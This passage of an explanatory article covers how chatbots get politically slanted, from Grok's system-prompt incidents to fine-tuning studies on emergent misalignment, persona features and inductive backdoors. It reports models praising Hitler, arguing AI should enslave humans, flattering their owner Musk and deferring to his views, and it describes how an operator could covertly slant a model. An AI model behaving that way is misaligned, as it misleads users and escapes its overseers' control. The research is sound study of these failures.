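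The *Times* also tested a business version of Grok that runs without these instructions. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral and resembled those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, so the shift most likely came from the prompt rather than the model's training. What happened in the days after the antisemitic posts also supports this explanation. xAI's first update after the posts moved Grok's answers clearly to the left, and another update reversed this within days, according to Heise's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*.

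Most of these answers would fit in a conservative newspaper. They show that an operator can use a few lines of text to slant a widely used chatbot without producing anything hateful. However, the reporters asked standard questions directly rather than in threads on X, and xAI blamed the threads for the posts of 8 July. An operator that relied on a similar questionnaire could therefore have approved a prompt that produced such posts in public.

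The slant was only partly covert. Musk complained about Grok's politics in public, and anyone could read the "politically incorrect" instruction on GitHub. But xAI described Grok as politically neutral, most people who used it on X had probably never seen a system prompt, and the lines that xAI later blamed for the July posts were not on GitHub.

### Whether an extreme model must break

Dan Williams, a philosopher, argues that pushing a capable model to an ideological extreme visibly breaks it. The posts of 8 July look like an example. If he is right, the public has some natural protection, because an operator could not push a model far without people noticing. Kambhampati, a computer scientist whom eWeek quotes from the *Times*, thinks that Grok is "not that easy to control", and points out that it still criticises Musk and his positions every day.

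An online commenter had taken nearly the opposite view in February 2025, when Grok 3 turned out to lean left despite Musk's promises. The commenter thought that giving a model a Republican persona was trivially easy and that xAI hadn't tried. By this account, Musk assumed that rival companies deliberately trained their models to be left-wing, so he had his staff leave that training out, and then found that the lean came from ordinary text. The commenter admitted having no specific evidence for this.

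The commenter was right that a mainstream partisan model is easy to produce. One-sentence prompts do it in experiments, and xAI's prompts produced much of the slant in the *Times* test. Kambhampati's observation shows that the control is incomplete, which matters more to an owner who wants agreement on every subject than to one who is content with a general tilt. The claim that xAI did not try may have been true of Grok 3 at its release, but it was out of date by July because xAI was changing the prompt every few days.

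Williams's argument concerns extremes, and the Grok incident is less useful evidence on that point than it seems. xAI wanted a provocative chatbot, not a Nazi one, and lost control of it. By xAI's account, two of the three lines responsible were about tone and engagement and had no political content. A militant group that wanted praise for Hitler would have considered the same posts a success, and nothing in them shows that the model had become less capable.

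People also learn about the slants that fail in public, so known cases will make failure look more common than it is. The missing experiment with gradually stronger instructions could test Williams's claim if it also measured the models' factual accuracy and consistency. In the Grok incident, xAI changed several instructions at once on a model whose training is secret, and the shift was in only one political direction.

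### Grok after July 2025

Later incidents had causes other than the "politically incorrect" phrase. Within days of Grok 4's release, users noticed that it sometimes searched X for Musk's opinions before answering a controversial question. When asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, it looked up Musk's posts on the subject. It did not do so when asked about the best type of mango. xAI had not told it to search for Musk's views. Willison thinks the model probably inferred from its prompt that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI, and then used his views as a guide to its own. Asking whom "one" should support, instead of whom "you" support, produced a longer answer with a range of sources.

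A model can thus slant towards its operator's owner without a written instruction to do so. Willison (2025) documents that on 15 July, xAI told Grok to base its answers on independent analysis and not on the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or "past Grok". The mention of past Grok was relevant because the model had also searched the web for its surname, found jokes about the previous week and answered "MechaHitler", so the posts of 8 July had become a source for its later answers.

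Some extreme content was deliberate. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* found that xAI's website exposed the instructions for several of Grok's characters. One was a conspiracy theorist instructed to convince users that a secret global cabal controls the world.

In November 2025, Grok began to make absurdly flattering claims about Musk, including that he was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed "adversarial prompting". In July, he had similarly blamed Grok's compliance with users. In April 2026, Grok wrongly reported that a poll had found the candidates for governor of Kyoto tied, apparently because it relied on an account that supported the challenger. A poor choice of source is enough to cause such an error, even without a slanted instruction.

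Grok's political answers have also changed between models. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) compared 250 conversations about abortion held with Grok 3 in February 2026 to 250 held with Grok 4.3 in July. The researchers varied the user's professed political identity, and another model scored the replies that took a position. The average score for strongly liberal users fell from 9.24 with Grok 3 to 4.41 with Grok 4.3, while the average for moderately liberal users was 5.05 with both models. The scores for the two groups were therefore much closer with Grok 4.3. Each average rests on only 22 to 44 replies, because both models usually avoided taking a position. The two models also have different weights, so this change, unlike the one the *Times* measured, may have come from training.

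## Fine-tuning on slanted but inoffensive data

Fine-tuning on 200 sober answers about economics can slant a model's answers on crime, health and the environment. Some models also make extreme remarks about ethnic groups or political violence even though their training data was inoffensive. The researchers in these experiments know exactly what they added to the model, whereas nobody outside xAI knows exactly what was added to Grok.

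### Openly political training data

Earlier work used data with an obvious political subject. In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to expand Pew Research Center survey questions into about 6,000 questions on six topics, and to write a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5 on about 1,000 answers from one side on one topic, after removing questions that touched on the other five. GPT-4 then labelled the fine-tuned models' answers as left (−1), neutral (0) or right (+1).

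GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 both moved in the intended direction on most topics, including topics they weren't trained on. GPT-3.5 leaned strongly right on science after training on right-leaning answers about race. On the economy, right-leaning training moved its average by nearly 2, the full length of the scale. Training Llama-2 on only 100 answers about gender shifted its positions on the economy and race in the direction of those answers. On immigration, 100 left-leaning answers moved a neutral model to about −0.7, but 100 right-leaning ones barely moved it. The lean still spread when Chen and colleagues mixed 1,000 political answers with about 50 times as many ordinary ones.

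The size of these shifts is uncertain. The template for collecting answers included an instruction for the models to express a distinct political ideology, which probably pushed scores towards the ends of the scale. Although the training answers didn't name a side, they contained arguments about guns, race and immigration, so anyone who reviewed the data would have known it was political.

### Measured answers on economics, music and HR

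Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, tested whether milder data has the same effect. They built sets of 50 to 200 questions and answers, each on one subject, and fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on one set at a time. The political sets are factually defensible, contain no slurs or conspiracy theories, and pass moderation filters.

The main set has 200 economics questions, each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer. On the best tax base, for instance, the right-leaning answer favours taxing consumption at low rates because taxes on capital distort investment. The left-leaning answer favours taxing capital income and wealth because they are concentrated among the rich. The balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness and administrative cost. All three read like a textbook. The slanted answers are selective in the same way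 as the answers about rent in the first section. Graham and colleagues also rewrote every answer in ChatGPT's friendly tone without changing the content.

Two music datasets contain answers to 100 casual questions about songs and artists. The answers in one suggest a working-class American conservative who prefers country music, while those in the other suggest a progressive who prefers pop, indie and hip-hop. Another pair, with no obvious political side, contrasts a snobbish admirer of classical music with someone who enjoys all kinds of music.

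The remaining political sets imitate data a business might use. One contains 62 practical finance questions with answers slanted either way. Another contains 50 pieces of HR advice that treat workplace problems as structural inequality. The HR set has no conservative counterpart, so it cannot show whether advice slanted the other way would spread as far.

### Breadth and amplification

To measure political lean, GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). Graham and colleagues define the ideological shift on a question p, along a dimension k such as social values, as

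Δₖ(p) = s̄ₖ(p, fine-tuned model) − s̄ₖ(p, original model)

where s̄ₖ is the average score over repeated answers to the same question. A negative shift is a move to the right and a positive one a move to the left.

Breadth is the range of subjects beyond the training topic on which the average shift differs significantly from zero. Amplification is the difference between the shift from fine-tuning and the shift from few-shot prompting, in which the original model sees a few of the training examples in its prompt.

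The right-economics model shows how the two can differ. On 25 economics questions kept out of the training, the original model averaged 0.54 and the fine-tuned model 0.31, a shift of −0.23. With five right-leaning examples in its prompt, the original model averaged 0.32, a shift of −0.22. Amplification was therefore −0.23 − (−0.22) = −0.01, or almost zero. On criminal justice, fine-tuning shifted the answers by −0.31, but the examples in the prompt shifted the original model's answers by +0.11, slightly to the left, so amplification was −0.31 − 0.11 = −0.42.

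### The average shift

The lean spread widely beyond economics in both models. Averaged over other subjects, the right-economics model shifted by −0.19 and the left-economics model by +0.17. A later run, which Graham and colleagues used to calculate confidence intervals, gives averages of −0.20 and +0.19 over ten political and cultural topics, and the shifts were significant on every topic. The right-economics model moved most on criminal justice (−0.32) and least on cultural taste (−0.13). The left-economics model moved most on history and health (both +0.23) and least on personal relationships (+0.15).

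Business data had nearly as much effect. The finance answers shifted the model by −0.14 or +0.13, depending on their slant, and the HR answers by +0.15. A company could therefore give its chatbot a general political lean without meaning to.

The shift also reached everyday subjects such as food and holiday plans, but answers about jigsaw puzzles and other hobbies, which served as a control, barely changed. Even choices between physical directions shifted. When asked to choose between pairs such as left and right or port and starboard, the original model picked the option on the "right" side 47% of the time, compared with 54% for the right-economics model and 42% for the left-economics model. Part of the spread to other subjects may therefore come from associations between words, which are much shallower than a political outlook.

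### Extreme answers on the right

An average can hide rare extreme answers, so Graham and colleagues measured these separately. They asked each model, in neutral wording, for its opinion of eight groups or topics, such as immigrants or gay marriage. They asked each question 20 times, for 160 answers per model. They also wrote two tests of 85 questions each, one for far-right views and one for far-left views. Many of these questions were leading. Some stated a bigoted claim as a shared premise or asked the model to argue for it. The tests score extremity from 0 to 1.

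| Training data for GPT-4.1 | Extreme answers to open questions | Score on the right-wing test | Score on the left-wing test |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None (original model)** | 0% | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| **Right economics** | 28% | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| **Left economics** | 1% | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| **Balanced economics** | 0% | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| **Right economics, assistant tone** | 2% | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| **Left economics, assistant tone** | 0% | 0.08 | 0.29 |
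| **Right music** | 51% | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| **Left music** | 6% | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| **HR advice** | 0% | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The right-economics model gave extreme answers to 28% of the open questions. The rate was 70% for the question about Jewish people and 45% for the one about Black people, but zero for the questions about gay marriage and women in leadership. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 7% to 48%, because there were only eight questions and the rates varied so much between them.

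"Extreme" covers a range of content here. When asked about Asian people, the model wrote that group differences in behaviour have a substantial hereditary component, in the same academic prose as its training data. Graham and colleagues also list among the extreme outputs a claim that low-skilled immigration lowers wages and costs the state money, which appears in ordinary conservative journalism. GPT-4.1 flagged the answers, and the researchers largely agreed when they read them. The 28% is therefore the share of answers that a careful reader might call extreme, and the share expressing open hatred is probably lower.

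The right-music model went further. About half its answers to the open questions were extreme, and one endorsed the old accusation that Jews hold too much power. Yet its average shift over the ten topics, −0.22, was close to the right-economics model's. An operator that checked only the average could not tell which model was more likely to cause a scandal.

These results don't support Williams's argument that an extreme model visibly breaks. The right-music model solved 95.5% of the problems on a school mathematics test, slightly more than the original model's 94.6%. Only the model fine-tuned on false claims about food safety lost much ability, falling to 78.4%.

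### Extreme answers on the left

The left-wing models' extreme answers were mostly about political violence and economic classes. The left-economics model scored 0.37 on the left-wing test, compared with 0.11 for the original model and 0.22 for the balanced one. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, it wrote that redistributing power typically takes violence or a credible threat of it, and that "nonviolent movements often achieve only symbolic gains". It also wrote an essay, on request, describing liberal democracy as a front for rule by property owners.

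Training on milder subjects produced similar answers. The HR model endorsed "direct action" to deter fascist organising. The model trained to enjoy all kinds of music argued that reforms which threatened those in power had almost always involved force, but the user had asked for the case for violence, so the model may simply have been following the request. The left-music model, however, called a landlord who lives off inherited property "mostly a parasite" in response to an open question about landlords.

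The eight open questions concern ethnic groups, immigrants, transgender people, gay marriage and women in leadership, most of them frequent targets of the far right. None concerns landlords, billionaires, the police or revolution, on which a far-left model would be more likely to say something extreme. The 28% and 1% figures therefore don't show that right-leaning data is dangerous and left-leaning data is safe. The 1% means that the left-economics model seldom attacked the groups in these questions. Graham and colleagues did not measure how often it would volunteer support for violence.

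The two 85-question tests are more balanced between left and right. The left-economics model's score rose more on the left-wing test (by 0.26) than the right-economics model's score did on the right-wing test (by 0.19). But one test's questions may be more leading than the other's, so this comparison isn't conclusive either.

### Why the right-economics model also failed the left-wing test

The right-economics model scored 0.31 on the left-wing test, which was higher than its score on the right-wing test. A simple move to the right would have lowered its left-wing score. The balanced model's scores also rose on both tests, though its training data favored neither side.

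Tone is a likely cause. A model that has learned to discuss every question in dry academic prose may engage with a shocking premise that the original model would have rejected. Results from the versions in an assistant tone fit this explanation. The assistant version with the same right-leaning content scored 0.29 on the right-wing test but only 0.14 on the left-wing one, so its extremism was mostly right-wing.

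In the first run, the balanced and right-economics models both scored 0.28 on the right-wing test. In a rerun with five answers per question, the original model scored 0.14, the balanced model 0.29 and the right-economics model 0.40. Balanced data therefore raised the score by more than half as much as right-economics data did. The leading questions evidently measure a general willingness to go along with the user as well as political slant. The open questions distinguish better between that willingness and slant, since the balanced model gave no extreme answers to them.

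### Balanced data moves the model too

Training on balanced economics data shifted the model's answers to the right on all ten topics, by 0.05 on average. Graham and colleagues suggest that such data still has right-leaning implications. A simpler possibility is that the balanced answers look right-wing only by comparison with the original model, which leaned slightly left. It scored 0.54 on economics, and the balanced data brought it to 0.50, the exact midpoint of the scale.

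How strong each side's data seems depends on the starting point. Measured from the original model, the right-economics and left-economics models moved about equally far. Measured from the balanced model, the left-leaning data moved it by about 0.25 and the right-leaning data by 0.15. Neither starting point is obviously correct, since the original model is what users had before, while the balanced model shows what fine-tuning on economics does without a slant.

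### What an assistant tone changes

Rewriting the answers in ChatGPT's usual tone weakened the average shift from −0.20 to −0.13 on the right and from +0.19 to +0.16 on the left. The share of extreme answers to the open questions fell much more, from 28% to 2% for the right-economics model. The model thus kept well over half of its slant but gave far fewer of the extreme answers that would have revealed it.

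The assistant version of the right-economics model kept nearly all of its slant on multiple-choice questions. When it had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning option, it picked the left one 27% of the time, compared with 23% for the academic version. Tone may affect how strongly a model expresses its politics in free text more than it affects which side the model takes.

In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found a comparable effect for emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on narrow bad examples. Changing only the format of the training data, for example from advice to code, reduced that behaviour by 52.5% on average.

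An assistant tone does not always prevent extreme answers. The classical-music model gave extreme answers to 7% of open questions in its academic version and 12% in its assistant version. The right-economics model also remained as extreme as before on the right-wing test, so a user who asked leading questions could still expose it.

### Examples in the prompt compared with fine-tuning

On economics itself, five examples in a prompt shifted the answers almost as much as fine-tuning did. On the ten other topics, prompting had a clear effect only when the examples leaned left. Left-leaning examples shifted the answers by an average of +0.15, compared with about +0.20 for fine-tuning. Right-leaning examples shifted them by only −0.01, compared with about −0.20 for fine-tuning.

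GPT-4.1's initial lean may explain some of this asymmetry, because a model that already leans left needs little fine-tuning to lean left on a new subject. Graham and colleagues also observe that the gap is widest where fine-tuning produces answers that safety training would normally suppress. According to their conference slides, examples in a prompt were not enough to induce extreme outputs.

The comparison was not quite even. The prompt had five examples and the training set had 200, which favours fine-tuning. But the prompt also included an instruction to keep the same values on all topics, which the fine-tuned model never received.

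Graham and colleagues recommend few-shot prompting, which takes little compute, as a way to preview the effects of fine-tuning on a dataset. It would have worked well for the left-leaning data. For the right-leaning data, it showed a shift in the wrong direction on criminal justice and no clear shift on six of the other nine topics, so an operator relying on it would have missed most of the slant's spread across topics.

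Other studies disagree about how much examples alone can do. Afonin et al. (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, found that narrow examples in a prompt can make a model broadly misaligned, and that larger models are typically more susceptible. Graham and colleagues saw no such effect when they put examples of insecure code in GPT-4.1's prompt. A LessWrong post, *In context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, reports that examples reproduced some of the unexpected effects of fine-tuning on harmless facts, but failed to do so with three published datasets, on German cities, Israeli dishes and bird names. Few-shot prompting may therefore be weak only with some models and datasets.

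Direct instructions can shift a model's answers further than either method. Told to act as a market-oriented economist, the original GPT-4.1 averaged 0.19 on the economics questions, to the right of the fine-tuned model's 0.31. An equivalent left-wing instruction moved it less than fine-tuning did, to 0.67 compared with 0.80. Graham and colleagues found that these instructions changed the model's tone strongly but its underlying views less coherently. Their result is about examples, so it does not contradict the large effects of one-sentence system prompts in other experiments.

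### When narrow data has no political direction

Training data with regional or cultural associations does not always shift a model's politics as expected. In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) trained one copy of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, to name favourite sports teams from the coastal United States and another to name teams from the South, using just under 100 examples for each. Terry expected the coastal model to become more liberal and the Southern one more conservative.

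Both fine-tuned models' political answers changed, but in much the same way and without a clear partisan direction. Terry asked for ratings from 0 to 9 on nine political questions. The original model almost always gave the same rating when a question was repeated, while the fine-tuned models' ratings varied more. Both sometimes rated their support for gay marriage at 1, compared with the original's 9, and often rated their support for the US immigration enforcement agency at 0, compared with the original's 5. Both became more supportive of gun rights but also gave high ratings to abortion.

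When Terry asked the models to explain their unusual ratings, some explanations were coherent, but others contradicted the ratings or made no sense. One Southern model gave gay marriage a 1, but its explanation was that the rating should have been a 9. Terry suggests that the training may simply have taught the models to express opinions, which the original model avoids doing, or made them less coherent.

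The music answers expressed tastes and values, such as a dislike of filthy lyrics, so they gave GPT-4.1 much more evidence of who might be speaking than the sports answers, which contained only team names. That may explain why music produced opposite political shifts and sports did not, though the models and tests also differed. If Terry had trained only the Southern model, its support for gun rights might have looked like a conservative shift. Graham and colleagues' evidence is stronger because their opposing datasets moved the same model in opposite directions.

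### Tests without a model as judge

GPT-4.1 judged the answers of models fine-tuned from GPT-4.1, so its own political lean could have distorted the scores. A test of 159 forced-choice questions avoided this problem because the answers were scored by matching letters. The right-economics model chose the left-coded option 23% of the time, the balanced model 60% and the left-economics model 84%.

The other check used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from Pew surveys and compared the models' answers with those of American voters. The original GPT-4.1's answers were more similar to Democrats' than to Republicans' by 0.047 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on right-leaning economics reduced this gap to 0.008, and training on left-leaning economics widened it to 0.072. The average slant is therefore real, although the survey showed smaller changes than the judge did.

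A slanted model can also look harmless in surveys. The right-economics model moved closer to Republicans without moving away from Democrats, so it represented Americans as a whole slightly better than the original did. Yet the same model gave extreme answers to more than a quarter of the open questions. The forced choices and surveys confirm the average slant but cannot confirm that those answers were extreme, which still depends on the GPT-4.1 judge and the researchers' own reading.

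### A smaller effect on Gemma

Graham and colleagues repeated the training on Google's Gemma 3 12B. Right-leaning economics data shifted the model's free-text answers by only −0.04, and left-leaning economics data shifted them by +0.09. The balanced control data shifted them further right, by −0.06, so on this measure the right-leaning data had no rightward effect beyond the control's.

The effect was clearer in the forced choices. Gemma picked the left-coded option 39% of the time before training, 32% after training on balanced economics data, 21% after right-leaning economics data and 46% after left-leaning economics data. The slant therefore spread in Gemma, but it appeared weakly when the model wrote freely. More intensive training strengthened it, so the difference from GPT-4.1 may partly reflect how intensively the researchers trained each model.

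They report no test of extreme answers for Gemma. The evidence that inoffensive political data leads to extreme remarks comes from a single model.

### Mixing in neutral data

Real training sets usually contain more than one kind of material. Graham and colleagues therefore mixed the economics answers with an equal number of neutral answers on programming, productivity and practical tasks. This reduced the right-economics model's average shift from −0.20 to −0.02, and only its answers on the environment and science still differed significantly from the original model's. The left-economics model kept about half its shift (+0.10) and still leaned left on all ten topics. The researchers attribute the difference to GPT-4.1's initial left lean, which the right-leaning data has to overcome.

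Mixing in neutral data also removed about two thirds of the right-economics model's increase on the right-wing test. Graham and colleagues say that left-side extremity barely changed, but their figures come from the right-wing test, where the left-economics model was no more extreme than the original even before mixing. Whether neutral data would make that model less open to political violence remains untested.

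Another safeguard limits which parts of the model can change. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four open models from the Llama and Qwen families on Chen and colleagues' data and found the same spread between topics. They then identified the small units inside each model that responded to political slant on every topic, and kept them fixed during fine-tuning. They report that this reduced the spread by about 20%, which appears to be the absolute fall in their error measure. For Llama 3.1 8B, that measure fell from 0.63 to 0.42 on average, a relative fall of one third. The reduction ranged from about half when the training topic was crime to 8% when it was science. Fixing the same number of random units did not help.

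Both safeguards are useful to a company that wants to avoid an accidental slant. An operator that wants the slant can leave them out.

### The age of GPT-4.1

These experiments used the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1. OpenAI (2026) removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but kept it available to operators. The company now recommends GPT-5.6 models as replacements for many of its older ones. Graham and colleagues tested no reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, so their percentages may not apply to the chatbots most people use today.

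OpenAI is also phasing out self-service fine-tuning of its models. According to its *Deprecations* list, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model on the platform lost access on 7 May 2026, while existing active customers can start new training until 6 January 2027. Fine-tuned models will keep working until OpenAI retires the base models they were built on, and by August 2026 it had not announced a retirement date for the full GPT-4.1. Operators can still fine-tune models with public weights, including Gemma, on their own computers, where no provider reviews the data.

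## Why a narrow slant spreads, and when it stays hidden

Graham and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 200 economics answers that contained nothing about policing, yet this shifted the model's answers on criminal justice. The leading explanation is that a model infers what kind of speaker would give the training answers, then answers other questions as that speaker would. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) set out this account in full in *The Persona Selection Model*, though they don't claim to have originated it.

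According to the persona account, the model learns to imitate many characters in pretraining, and the developer's later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful assistant. Fine-tuning the model on an answer to a question then makes the assistant more like the sort of person who would give that answer.

Each training answer therefore works as evidence about the speaker. For two possible speakers, A and B, the rule for updating the odds is

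P(A | answers) / P(B | answers) = [P(A) / P(B)] × [P(answers | A) / P(answers | B)]

Suppose a conservative economist is only 5% more likely than a neutral assistant to give each of 200 answers. If the answers count as independent evidence, together they multiply the odds in favour of the economist by 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. These numbers are invented, and training does not explicitly do this calculation, but the example shows how a set of answers can identify a speaker when no single answer does. Some people who would write such answers also hold extreme views, so the model may pick up some of those views.

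### What insecure code did to GPT-4o

The best-known evidence for the persona account comes from a programming experiment. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. It also gave malicious answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, for example by praising Nazi ideology or arguing that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1, while weaker models hardly showed the effect.

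Betley and colleagues compared this model with three others. They trained one on secure code and one to comply with harmful requests. They trained the third on the same insecure code, but the user in each example had asked for it, say for a security class. None became misaligned to a similar degree. The third comparison is the most informative, because the code was the same and only the apparent motive for writing it had changed. Betley and colleagues therefore suggest that the effect depends on the intent implied by the training examples.

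They also found the effect in a base model, so a developer's safety training can't be what makes emergent misalignment possible.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), showed that the training data need not be harmful. They fine-tuned a model on individually harmless biographical facts that together matched Hitler, and the model took on his persona. In a related experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, a model trained to use archaic names for birds later gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s. The bird names and the number of states are logically unrelated, but both fit the kind of person who would use those names, someone living in the nineteenth century.

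### Persona features inside the model

These models' behaviour fits the persona account, but other explanations might fit it too. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, therefore looked for the personas inside GPT-4o. They first fine-tuned it separately on false advice in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. The model became broadly misaligned in every case, and subtly false advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously false advice.

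They then used a sparse autoencoder to break the model's activations into simpler patterns, called features. Of 2.1 million features, they picked the 1,000 whose activity had risen most after the harmful fine-tuning. They added each one to the original model's activations to see whether its answers became malicious, and subtracted it from the fine-tuned models' activations to see whether their answers stopped being malicious. Ten features had the strongest effect in both directions.

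In ordinary text, the most powerful of the ten features responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" feature. Its activity separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. Several of the other nine respond to sarcasm or satire, which makes sense because people who write terrible advice are often joking. The fine-tuned model may therefore blend several characters.

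In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four models with public weights. Strengthening single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. Vetter and colleagues also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination.

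The persona features exist, they respond to characters in ordinary text, and changing them changes the model's behaviour. This is the best-supported part of the persona account. It is less certain that fine-tuning produces its effects mainly through these features. Even if a feature can turn misbehaviour on and off, it may be only one of several ways that training causes it. Wang and colleagues call their account a "plausible explanation".

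### From villains to political characters

Graham and colleagues infer a persona from their politically slanted models' answers. They leave examining the models' internals to future work. The right-economics model took race science seriously when a user presented it in academic language, but it resisted conspiracy theories. The classical-music model leaned right on taboo subjects such as race but left on the environment and personal relationships. A simple move to the right would not produce this mixture, but a persona like a snobbish professor might.

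A comparison of two food-safety datasets gives stronger evidence. Both contained the same accurate facts, but one was written in plain scientific prose and the other in the voice of a wellness magazine. On a 0-to-1 scale of credulity about health, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.06 after training on the scientific version and rose by 0.49 after training on the wellness version. The difference must come from the voice. The judge that scored the answers may have mistaken some of the wellness tone for credulity. But more than style had changed, because the wellness-trained model also pushed back less when users expressed dangerous delusions (0.58, compared with 0.74 for the original model).

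A simpler explanation for why a slant spreads between political topics is that a model uses many of the same internal units, or neurons, for all of them. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a left-leaning and a right-leaning version of each of their models on each of six topics. For each topic, they selected the 5% of the model's neurons whose activity differed most between the two versions. About 4.35% of the model's neurons were selected for all six topics, so nearly nine tenths of each selection was shared.

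They then copied the activity of these neurons from a right-leaning version into the original model, which leaned left. Copying the shared neurons moved Llama 3.1 8B's answers to the right across topics, while copying the neurons specific to one topic mainly moved its answers on that topic. The other three models behaved similarly.

Shared neurons can explain why training a model on race changes its answers about the economy, even if the model has not adopted a persona. They less easily explain why a model with a taste for country music makes remarks about Jews, or why one with a taste for classical music leans right on some subjects and left on others. The persona account explains more of the findings, but for political slants it is still an inference from the models' answers.

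### Slants that come from a prompt

The persona account also applies, at least in part, to prompts. Runjin Chen and others (2025) identified "persona vectors", directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as malice, flattery and a tendency to make things up. According to Marks and colleagues, system prompts, examples in the conversation and training data can all strengthen the same vectors, and strengthening them produces the trait. A prompt and a training set can therefore work through the same internal representations. These traits were not political, but Kozlowski and colleagues found that a one-sentence partisan prompt reproduces some effects of partisan training, which is consistent with a shared mechanism.

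However, a prompt that names a political party leaves the model little to infer about the speaker. The persona account explains more when a prompt has no political content, as with the character sketches Civelli and colleagues used. An instruction to match the tone of a thread, like the one in the Grok incident, may work without any particular character.

Naming a persona can also produce a caricature. Graham and colleagues reanalysed a model that another team had fine-tuned to claim that it was conscious. The model had also developed related preferences. Fine-tuning gave an average score of 31.5% for these preferences and examples in a prompt gave 27.4%, but a prompt that assigned the persona outright gave 82.3%.

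A model's existing character also limits how much a prompt can change its behavior. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B, until it accepted every harmful request in their test. A system prompt telling it to refuse such requests reduced this to 26.2%. The original model accepted none of the requests by default, but accepted 76.1% when given a malicious prompt. If political slants behave the same way, an operator's prompt will shift a model's default politics without fully replacing them.

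### Why the broad change is easier to learn

An operator might want a slant on only one subject, or a mild slant on all of them. In *Mecha-Hitler, Grok, and why it's so hard*, a blog post about the July 2025 Grok incident, Goedecke argues that it is hard to make a model "only a little bit right-wing". In his view, training also pulls the model towards traits close to the intended ones, to the point of praising Hitler.

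Soligo and colleagues (2026) make a related claim in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*. As Graham and colleagues summarise it, a broad change of persona is easier for a model to learn than a narrow one. A possible reason is that, to give bad advice only about medicine, a model must learn both to give bad advice and to check whether the question is medical. If every training example is medical, the check never improves the model's score, so training doesn't push the model to learn it. Giving bad advice in general requires only the first change, and the model has already learned characters who do this from pretraining.

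Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also looked for narrow solutions by trying different learning schedules on one narrow dataset. No successful run fitted the training data as well as the others while behaving better elsewhere. The model's activations before fine-tuning also helped to predict which questions it would later answer badly, so where the bad behaviour spreads seems to depend partly on what the model had already learned.

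Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured the relation between learning and spread. They fine-tuned five models from four families on unsafe advice or on flattery in one domain, such as medicine, and tested them in others, such as home repairs. They describe the results with the equation

Φ⁻¹(p_other) ≈ α + β Φ⁻¹(p_trained)

Here p_trained is the share of answers that show the behaviour in the training domain, and p_other is the share in another domain. The probit function, Φ⁻¹, converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 16% becomes −1, 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The slope β measures how much the behaviour rises in the other domain as it rises in the training domain.

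In Mukherjee and colleagues' main comparison, the results from the different models lay close to a straight line for all 14 pairs of domains. Changing the learning rate, the length of training or the usual settings that limit how much a model changes mostly moved a model along the line. These settings reduced the spread between domains mainly by making the model learn less of the intended behaviour. The line was less exact for prediction. When they used four models to predict the fifth for unsafe advice, the median R² (the share of variation explained) was 0.67.

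The slope did change with which layers training could alter. With unsafe medical advice, β for home repairs was 0.63 when training could alter only the model's first three layers, and 0.37 when it could alter only the last three. If unsafe answers rose from 50% to 84% in medicine and started at 16% in home repairs, the home repairs rate would rise to about 36% with the steeper slope and 26% with the shallower one. A fairly narrow change is therefore possible, but ordinary fine-tuning does not produce it.

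Training only certain layers might not keep a political slant from spreading to other topics. Mukherjee and colleagues found that flattery appeared at almost the same rate in other domains as in the training domain, whichever layers they trained, but they did not test politics. Zhang and colleagues found political neurons mostly in the last layers, so training only those layers could still change the neurons that political topics share.

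These results show that an operator would find it hard to slant a model strongly on immigration without also changing its answers on health, but they don't rule out a mild general slant. The right-economics model moved by only about a fifth of the scale on other subjects, so Goedecke is wrong if he means that the typical answer must become extreme. He is closer to the truth about rare answers, since that model also made extreme remarks that appeared nowhere in its training data.

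### Slants that appear only in some contexts

Some researchers doubt that emergent misalignment is as stable as the persona account suggests. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reproduced it but found it highly sensitive to minor properties of the training data. A difference in answer length explained most of the apparent cure when a handful of good examples realigned a misaligned model almost at once. After equalising the lengths, the researchers could misalign and realign the same model repeatedly. They also found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature.

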